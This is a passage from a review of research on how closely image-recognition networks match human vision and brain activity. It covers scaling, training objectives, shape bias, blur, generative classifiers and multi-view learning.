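| | NASNet-L | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Training data | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 77.7% | 38.3% |
| | ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet-21K | 83.8% | 44.6% |

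Label smoothing and cosine softmax are small changes to the usual objective for learning labels, yet they produced a seven-point difference in agreement with people. MoCo-v2 learns to place two altered copies of a photograph close together and different photographs far apart. SwAV, which does not push different photographs apart in this way, was more accurate on ImageNet but agreed with people less than MoCo-v2 did. Two very different architectures trained with the same objective differed in agreement by only about one point, and the number of parameters (adjustable weights) was unrelated to agreement. Results from the arrangement experiments had the same overall pattern.

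Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a linear transformation to some of the THINGS choices and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Agreement with human choices rose from 46.7% to 60.6% for one version of CLIP, but only from 50.5% to 53.8% for AlexNet, so CLIP overtook AlexNet. The same transformation also improved agreement in the two arrangement experiments, although it was not fitted to their data.

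After the transformation, the networks trained with text and the one trained on three billion labelled images all scored between about 60% and 61.5%. The text-trained networks had learned from datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubt that more images alone would close the remaining gap. Avitan and Golan's later results on flexible transformations suggest some caution about such close scores.

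More data did not always help. After the transformation, training on ImageNet-21K still gave ViT-B/16 a six-point advantage, but a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, scored about 51% with either dataset. The content of the dataset mattered too. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs created partly to make networks more human-like, agreed with people less than matching networks trained on ImageNet.

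The networks represented some concepts worse than others. An earlier analysis had described people's choices with 45 dimensions, such as food or vehicles, and Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the dimension that best explained each choice. Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' representations, but sports equipment and royal objects were much harder, especially for networks trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks made many errors even on triplets where people's choices were very consistent, while the text-trained networks and the three-billion-image network made almost none.

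Objects connected with sport or royalty often look different from one another, so learning to name each one separately does little to make a network group them. But text did not help with every concept, and before the transformation the text-trained networks were among the worst on vehicles.

### Learning a new rule

Similarity judgments test how a network arranges objects by default. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested whether 86 networks could also predict how people learn something new about images.

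In one experiment, 91 people had to work out which of two dinosaurs would like the object in each of 120 images. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two images and then saw how many points each image was worth. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related an object was. No image appeared twice, so people could not succeed by memorising answers.

For each network, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the network's representations of the images a person had already seen. They used its prediction for the next image to predict that person's choice, and scored the result by:

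R² = 1 − (model's loss / loss from random guessing)

The loss here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Random guessing gives p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A model that always gave the person's choice a probability of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.36 and an R² of about 0.49.

All but one of the representations predicted people's choices better than chance. The seven best predictors in the category task and the six best in the reward task were all versions of CLIP. In the category task, 14 representations predicted choices better than the features that defined the rule.

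CLIP's training sets were also among the largest, at 400 million to two billion images. To separate the objective from the data, Demircan and colleagues compared existing networks trained on the same set of about 15 million captioned images. Some had learned to match images with captions, some to match altered copies of the same image, and some to do both. At every network size, the caption-matching networks predicted people's choices better than the image-matching networks, and those trained to do both predicted them best. The objective therefore seems to matter in its own right, although captions give a network information that images alone may not.

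This matched comparison contradicted some of the correlations found across the whole collection. Vision networks that separated object classes more cleanly tended to predict people better overall, but in the matched comparison the image-only networks separated the classes more cleanly and predicted people worse.

Networks with more parameters predicted people's choices better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Demircan and colleagues note that this conflicts with the earlier result on similarity judgments, and suggest this is because their tasks demanded more of people. Other differences between the networks could also explain the correlation. It was calculated across networks with very different training, as in the example of the six networks, whereas the earlier study compared sizes within families trained on ImageNet.

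### Brain recordings from eight datasets

Studies of brain activity also suggest that architecture has little effect among well-trained networks. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* compared 72 networks with human functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow, in 16 visual regions. Even removing convolution made very little difference. Conwell and colleagues (2024) extended this approach with more controlled comparisons and, according to Demircan and colleagues, found no consistent correlation between a network's number of parameters and its match to activity in visual cortex.

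Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, varied size and data more systematically. They used more than 600 networks, most of them from a collection in which the number of training images ranged from 565 to 1.4 million. Eight datasets supplied the brain activity, including recordings from electrodes in macaques, human fMRI, and electrical and magnetic signals measured outside the head. The researchers fitted a curve to the relation between scale and the match to brain activity, S:

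S = E − A × (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

X is the amount of data, computation or parameters, and E is the level that S approaches as X grows. The other constants set the curve's shape. Suppose E = 0.55, A = 0.5 and α = 0.3, X counts images in thousands, and the λ term is negligible. S would be about 0.30 with 10,000 images, 0.42 with 100,000 and 0.49 with a million. Each tenfold increase halves the remaining distance to 0.55.

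The real curves also levelled off in every dataset. Adding data helped more than adding parameters, which stopped helping sooner. Architecture mattered a great deal when there were few training images. The recurrent network CORnet-S did well after very little training, while vision transformers lagged behind. With more data the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. This may explain why studies of fully trained networks find so little effect of architecture.

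### The hypothesis that large models converge

One possible reason for such similar scores is that capable networks learn much the same representation. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more varied data. This would apply even to an image network and a text network, because images and text reflect the same world.

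Their evidence came from comparing how vision and language models represent matching images and captions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that two features of this comparison favour large models:

- Larger models usually represent each input with more numbers. When there are many numbers and few inputs, some similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated representations.
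- Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score by luck.

To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their captions, and repeated the entire comparison many times. They then calculated:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

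Here s is the original score, and τ is a threshold that scores from shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. If s = 0.40 and τ = 0.30, the calibrated score is 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 images with captions. Most of the trend disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. The correlation between one such measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that lists each input's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many appear on both lists. More capable language models shared more of these neighbours with the vision models, but did not match them better on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

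Later work disputes how to interpret this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global, and argues that models converge in structure more than in exact geometry. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes that result as a trend with model size that weakened when the test allowed less difference in lengths.

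Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people, so none of this shows that they are converging on human vision. There is some evidence, however, that networks and the human brain share a core set of dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions most similar to human brain activity were those that recur across very different networks. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

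Mineault suggests that this measure mainly reflects the dimensions along which a network's responses vary most, so a network can share a few strong dimensions with the brain and still have many weaker ones that the brain lacks. *Representation Biases* similarly warns that networks represent some features much more strongly than others, which can distort comparisons with brains. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains are not converging, because networks have explained only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons for the past ten years.

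### Why the results on scale disagree

The effect of scale depends on the study and on what it measured:

| Factor | Compared with | Effect on the match | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Similarity judgments | None within families | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| Parameters | Choices while learning | Positive, but mixed with other factors | Demircan and colleagues |
| Parameters | Visual cortex | No consistent correlation | Conwell and colleagues |
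| Parameters | Eight brain datasets | Positive, levels off early | Gokce and colleagues |
| Training data | Similarity judgments | Larger, more varied sets usually help, up to a point | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| Training data | Choices while learning | Positive, but mixed with other factors | Demircan and colleagues |
| Training data | Eight brain datasets | Positive, levels off | Gokce and colleagues |
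| Objective | Similarity judgments | Substantial | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| Objective | Choices while learning | Captions beat images alone | Demircan and colleagues |
| Architecture | Similarity judgments | Very small | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
| Architecture | Eight brain datasets | Large with little data, small with much | Gokce and colleagues |
| ImageNet accuracy | Similarity judgments | Almost none | Muttenthaler and colleagues |
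| ImageNet accuracy | Eight brain datasets | Positive, weaker at the top | Gokce and colleagues |
| ImageNet accuracy | Monkey IT and human importance maps | Positive, then negative | Linsley and colleagues |

The results in the last two rows conflict most sharply. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks matched brain activity better in every region they examined. Accuracy and brain match still had a correlation of 0.67 among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy. But Linsley and colleagues found that the match to IT worsened once accuracy rose above about 70%.

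Much of this conflict may come from the range of accuracies each study covered. If the range starts at 40%, the correlation between accuracy and brain score can be strongly positive even if brain scores decline among the most accurate networks. For example, suppose networks with accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% have brain scores of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.53. The correlation is 0.93, although the most accurate network has a lower brain score than the one before it. Analyzing networks above 70% separately would be a better test for such a decline.

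The studies also used different kinds of network. Many of the weaker networks in the 2026 study had seen very few images, so their accuracy partly reflected how much they had learned about natural images. Linsley and colleagues drew on a public library that includes many of the most accurate networks available, whose accuracy may differ for other reasons. Range may not fully explain the difference in results, however, because Gokce and colleagues also tested 12 large public networks, trained on up to 2.2 billion images, and these broadly followed the predicted plateau, with no clear decline.

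Averaging over eight brain datasets that cover both early and late visual areas could hide a decline in one region. The choice of region is not a complete explanation, though, because the 2026 study found an especially strong positive correlation with accuracy in IT (0.83 in one dataset of electrode recordings). That correlation covers the whole range of accuracy, so it cannot rule out a decline at the highest accuracies.

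The scores already allow for noise in the recordings, and most remain well below the maximum, so noise alone does not explain the plateau. Part of it may come from the weighted sums used to predict brain activity. Gokce and colleagues found that these predictions kept improving as they fitted the weights to more brain data. Too little data could therefore lower every network's score and hide differences between the best ones.

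Further training on brain recordings also raised the scores slightly, so the plateau is not a fixed limit of the architecture. In a small vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A better match to the brain therefore does not require better recognition.

A model's match to behaviour and its match to brain activity can respond differently to scale. Mineault describes an earlier study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which the match to behaviour kept improving with more data while the match to brain activity levelled off. The behavioural result fits the 2021 benchmark, where models with larger training sets made more human-like errors, though the Gestalt tests showed that newer models do not always match human behaviour better.

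Some behavioural gaps have closed almost completely. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* tried to predict people's judgments of how different two four-sided shapes look. Earlier work had needed a symbolic model, based on the shapes' geometric properties, to explain these judgments. Once a version of DINOv3, a recent network trained without labels, was included, the symbolic model added nothing useful. That version already correlated highly with people's judgments, so the result shows what the best networks can do rather than what is typical.

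Different measures of behaviour also rank networks differently. The networks that best predicted people's choices in the learning tasks tended to predict THINGS similarity judgments well (correlation of 0.54) but to match the image regions people consider important poorly (correlation of −0.48). A larger network can therefore become more human-like on one measure and less so on another.

Two networks that seem to have reached the same plateau in predicting brain responses to ordinary photographs might still differ considerably on other images. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared AlexNet with a vision transformer. On images like those used to fit the predictions, AlexNet explained more variance in early visual areas and the transformer explained more in later ones, by at most 10 percentage points. On out-of-distribution synthetic images,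 the transformer explained more in both, by up to 25 points.

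## Training experiments that change one factor

Researchers can test whether a factor makes a network more human-like by training two networks that differ only in that factor. This lets them control what changes, which they can't do when comparing networks from a public library. These experiments have used repainted photographs, adversarial training, human similarity judgments and human importance maps, and each made networks more human-like on at least one measure.

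*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, shows how easy it is to change two factors by accident. A ResNet-50 trained on labels had a shape bias of 21.9%, while one trained by SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%. The two differed in their objective, because SimCLR uses no labels and learns to represent altered copies of a photograph similarly. They also differed in their training images, which SimCLR blurs and distorts in colour. A network trained on labels with the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%, so the alterations, not the objective, seem to explain the gain.

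Even in a well-controlled experiment, two training runs with the same settings produce slightly different networks, so confirming a small effect takes several runs. A change that makes a network more human-like also may not explain why people see as they do. For example, training on photographs repainted as paintings can make a network more human-like, but people don't learn to see from such images.

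### Cropping, blur, noise and colour

Training programs usually crop each photograph at random, keeping between 8% and 100% of its area, and enlarge the crop to a standard size. A small crop of a cat may contain fur but no outline, so Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping teaches networks to rely on texture. Training on centre crops instead raised the shape bias of all four networks they tested. In ResNet-50, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

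They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The shape and texture columns give the share of all cue-conflict images that the network classified by each cue.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape | Texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
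| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias does not come only from worse recognition of texture. The bias is still far below the 95.9% measured in people. Most of the improvement on sketches came with the first change, colour distortion. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but accuracy on sketches by less than one point, so they seem to have affected which cue the network follows when shape and texture conflict more than how well it recognises drawings.

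### Growing up with blurred vision

Newborns have blurred vision, need strong contrast and see little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered training images to imitate how human vision develops from birth to age 25. They based the changes on curves fitted to published measurements of visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity at different ages. One pass through the training data represented one, two or four months of life, depending on the version.

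- **Acuity.** The program blurs each image by σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x), where σ is the width of the blur in pixels, w is the width of the image and x is acuity written as a fraction. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and the normal adult value of 20/20 gives 0.3.
- **Contrast sensitivity.** The program splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold.
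- **Colour.** The program mixes a grey version of the image with the coloured one, and the coloured version's share grows from 0% to 100%.

The contrast threshold at age t, in months, is:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how strict the threshold is at birth, and λ sets how fast it falls. Suppose β = 0.0001 and λ = 100. At one month, with C = 0.2, the program deletes patterns with less than 0.00008 of the strongest pattern's power. At 200 months, with C = 0.9, the threshold is 16 times lower, so the program keeps much more of the image.

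Lu and colleagues used three datasets: ImageNet, ecoset (1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories) and a smaller version of ecoset with 280,000 photographs. On the full ecoset, a standard ResNet-50 had 34% shape bias and 63.0% accuracy. The version of the schedule that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version that favoured shape reached 90% shape bias, at the lower end of the human range. The balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels. These figures are medians over 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the overall percentages in other studies.

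Contrast sensitivity had the largest effect on shape bias. In one set of experiments, the full schedule gave a shape bias of 85%, contrast alone 73%, acuity and colour together 44%, and acuity alone 41%, compared with 34% for standard training. Most earlier work had concentrated on blur, but Lu and colleagues suggest that a contrast threshold removes texture more selectively, because strong patterns carry an object's overall structure while weak ones mostly carry texture. They trained only one network for each combination, but a difference of about 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

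The network made fewer shape-based choices when the researchers shuffled the levels of acuity, contrast and colour in time than when it saw them in the natural order. With the natural order, shape bias was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months and stayed fairly stable as the images became clearer, so a preference for shape produced by poor early vision can persist after vision improves.

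A model can have a high shape bias and still recognise overall form poorly, so a further test used 6,874 scenes whose contents were arranged into a hidden shape, such as a teapot formed by parts of a city. The standard ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of the images, the accuracy-favouring version in 16.4% despite its high shape bias, and the shape-favouring version trained on ImageNet in 36.2%. Lu and colleagues describe the task as effortless for people, so even the best of these scores is probably far below human performance.

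GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2%, but this comparison with vision-language models is weak. According to the paper's main text, the researchers told these models to look for the shape. In the prompt given in the methods section, however, the only instruction is to choose the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels, and a model that names the scene has followed it.

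The schedule also made networks more robust. On severely distorted images, they were about twice as accurate as the standard network for noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. They were nearly as accurate as people on blurred objects and faces. Under one common adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. That attack changed brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the step between levels in an ordinary 256-level image file, so the network may still be easy to fool with larger changes that people would hardly notice.

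### Classifying by generating

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier works the other way round and estimates how probable the image would be if each label were true. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem makes the best answer the label under which the image is most probable:

answer = the label y with the highest p(image | y)

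*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a plausible reason why this should help. It argues that a generative model has to account for the whole image, so it cannot stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers. For the two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added noise to a test image and had the model remove it once for every category, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original image. The third generator, Parti, builds images piece by piece and gives the probability of an image directly.

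On the cue-conflict images, the three generators had shape biases of 92% to 99%, compared with 96% for people. Across the 17 image sets of the 2021 benchmark, Imagen and Stable Diffusion were nearly as accurate as people, and Imagen's kappa with people was 0.31, the highest known at the time. All three generators did much worse than people on rotated images. Imagen also did badly on images that kept only fine detail, but matched people on blurred ones.

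Imagen's results suggested that coarse structure might explain the high shape bias. To test one possible cause, Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. Training with noise raised kappa slightly, from 0.21 to 0.24, but adding noise to the test images lowered it to 0.18, so the network's errors became less like humans' even though its shape bias moved closer to theirs. The test noise also lowered accuracy from 57% to 43%.

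As Jaini and colleagues acknowledge, the generators differed from ordinary classifiers, and from one another, in size, training data, resolution and text processing, so the comparison was not controlled. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) adds that most later work used diffusion models, so it is unclear which of their properties other generative classifiers share.

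### Blurring the test images

Imagen processed the test images at 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking an image removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shrinking alone could explain Imagen's human-like results. Without changing the weights of a large version of CLIP, they tested it on images that they had either blurred or shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again. The table compares the results with those of the generators.

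| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, original images | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, shrunken images | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

With blurred images, CLIP matched the human averages for shape bias and accuracy, and its kappa was halfway between Imagen's and the human level. Blurring also raised shape bias and kappa in almost all the other networks tested, although too much blur lowered kappa. A network therefore does not need a generative objective to get human-like results on this benchmark, and Imagen's lead in kappa is poor evidence that human vision works by generating images.

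The generative objective may still contribute to shape bias. Stable Diffusion processed the test images at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, so shrinking images to 64 pixels cannot explain their shape biases of over 90%. But their kappa values were no higher than CLIP's on the original images, so there is little evidence that the objective made their errors more human-like.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect of blur to the conditions under which people took the test. The eye and the early stages of visual processing pass on some levels of detail better than others, and they pass on fine detail especially poorly when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. The most effective blur, 2.5 pixels wide, closely resembled this human filter. Applying an estimate of the human filter itself gave a kappa of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur. Part of the gap in the 2021 benchmark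 therefore seems to exist because networks received detail that people could not see in the time available. The researchers did not test longer exposures, at which people see more fine detail.

Training on blurred images has a smaller effect on kappa. Wolff and colleagues cite earlier networks whose kappa rose only slightly after such training and stayed below 0.2. Those networks also differed from CLIP in other ways, so the small gain is more informative than the low final score. One likely reason for the small gain is that a network trained on blurred images learns to cope with blur, so it no longer fails on the images that blur makes hard for people.

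Some of CLIP's gain may come from matching human accuracy. Blurring lowered its accuracy to the human average, and equal accuracy allows a higher kappa. A control that lowered accuracy by the same amount without removing fine detail would show how much this contributed. The researchers also chose the best blur on the same images they used to report its score.

### The highest score the benchmark allows

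A model's kappa with people could be higher than the 0.43 between people. Suppose three people each name five of ten images correctly. Each person matches the majority in being right or wrong on eight images and differs from it on two, and no two people differ from it on the same image. Any two people then agree on six images, for a kappa of 0.2. A model that always matches the majority agrees with each person on eight images, for a kappa of 0.6.

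Wolff and colleagues used the human answers in the benchmark to calculate the highest average kappa a model could have with the participants. For every possible number of correct answers, they found the set of images a model would have to get right to maximize this value. The maximum over the whole benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its kappa has to approach zero.

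A model therefore cannot score full marks on the benchmark for both accuracy and human-like errors. A kappa of 0.37 leaves considerable room for improvement, but 0.674 is not a realistic target because the calculation uses the participants' actual answers, including lapses and lucky guesses, which no model could predict from the images.

### Several views of the same scene

Most networks learn from unrelated still images, while people move around and see the same things from many positions. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested four transformers trained on sets of images, each set showing one scene from different positions. These networks learn to predict spatial facts such as each point's distance and the camera's position. The most successful, VGGT, has no geometric rules built in.

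The test was the one on which people had easily beaten DINOv2 and CLIP in 2024, where two images show one object from different viewpoints and a third shows a different object. Nobody trained VGGT for this task. The researchers used the confidence values that it produces along with its estimates of depth. In simplified form, its training objective for one pixel is to minimise:

loss = c × e − α × ln(c)

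Here c is the confidence, e is the error in the estimated depth and α is a constant. The loss is lowest when c = α/e, so the network learns to give low confidence where its error is likely to be large. The network can match surface points between two images of the same object, which should raise its confidence. Suppose its average confidence is 5 for images A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. Image C has the lowest average over its two pairs, so it counts as the network's answer.

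VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2 28.5% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. The human data came from more than 300 people and about 25,000 trials.

Trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. When Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence, human accuracy was 63.0% in the group where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% in the group where it was most confident. People also took longer on trials where VGGT's answer settled only in a later layer. The correlation between human response time and the layer where the answer settled was 0.80 when averaged over groups of trials, but averaging removes most of the variation between trials. Across single trials, after controlling for confidence, it was only 0.16. The researchers note that people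 move their eyes while they solve these problems and VGGT does not, so the match may mean only that both need more processing for harder trials.

VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, which makes the comparison between them better controlled, since the improvement must come from the later stages or from the scoring method. But training is not the only difference. VGGT also has additional layers, processes two images together, and was scored by its confidence rather than by the similarity of its representations. The other three multi-view networks did not reach the human level, so learning from several views is not enough. The result shows that a network can match people on this task without learning object names, but not whether the same training would help with silhouettes or visual anagrams.

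### Whether convolution prevents networks from learning shape

If changing the training images can make a convolutional network prefer shape, architecture is not the only cause of texture bias. Kayyam argues, however, that such training changes the network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and expects that no amount of data will fix this bias in feedforward convolutional networks. In this view, small receptive fields favour local detail, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define a shape. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam adds that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects local fragments of contour.

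Kayyam supports this with a small experiment in which every training image showed either a striped square or a dotted circle, so shape and texture predicted the label equally well. On test images with the textures swapped, the networks mostly classified by texture. Images with only texture were also easier for them to classify than images with only shape. But the same was true of a vision transformer and a simple network with no convolution, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment shows which of two sufficient cues a network comes to rely on, but not whether it can learn the other.

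Hermann and colleagues tested that ability directly. They used large letters made of many small copies of another letter and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small ones. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples. The small letters carry no information about the large one, so the networks must have used the arrangement of the copies, at least over the distance needed to tell one letter from another.

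A network that gives texture-biased answers can still encode shape internally, as *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on the convolutional layers of ImageNet-trained networks and could identify the shape in cue-conflict images with 77.9% accuracy for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with about 6% by chance. Shape accuracy fell in the layers that followed, which suggests that the final stages discard some of this information.

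Swapping parts of the architecture has had small or inconsistent effects on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation through which transformers exchange information. With the same training settings, shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. However, the attention covered only a small neighbourhood, so the experiment did not test the long-range exchange that DINOv2 uses on visual anagrams. Recurrence did not have a reliable effect either. Among three related networks modelled on the visual system, the two with recurrent connections had shape biases of 36.7% and 20.3%, and the one without had 14.9%, but the networks also differed in other ways.

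**Sparse responses.** Only a few neurons in visual cortex tend to respond strongly to any one image, which is called sparse coding. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* by keeping only each filter's strongest responses across the image, such as the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero. Adding this step to AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining raised their shape bias to about the level of the best vision transformers in the comparison.

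The researchers then trained ResNet-18 with and without one such layer on two sets of ten ImageNet classes, three times each. The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs repainted in an unrelated style.

| Training | Set 1, ordinary | Set 1, repainted | Set 2, ordinary | Set 2, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| With sparse responses | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |

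Because only one layer changed, the gain of 6 to 7 points on repainted photographs is good evidence that architecture can affect how much a network depends on texture. But networks still lost much of their accuracy when the style changed, and the researchers had chosen classes with distinctive shapes. Kayyam found that sparse responses helped with the squares and circles but not with textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing. Sparse responses also did little to improve performance on visual anagrams. They seem to weaken the influence of texture without making a network better at recognizing overall form.

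In the recorded talk *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) argues for changing architectures, training data and learning methods together. One example in the talk shows how hard it is to credit an improvement to architecture. Serre's students took HMAX, a model of the visual system older than AlexNet, and trained it on ImageNet with current methods. Its accuracy was about 40% at first, rose to roughly AlexNet's level with more input filters, and reached about 75% with other modern techniques, some of which also changed its layers. To test Kayyam's claim fairly, researchers would need to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same images with the same objective, then compare them on visual anagrams.
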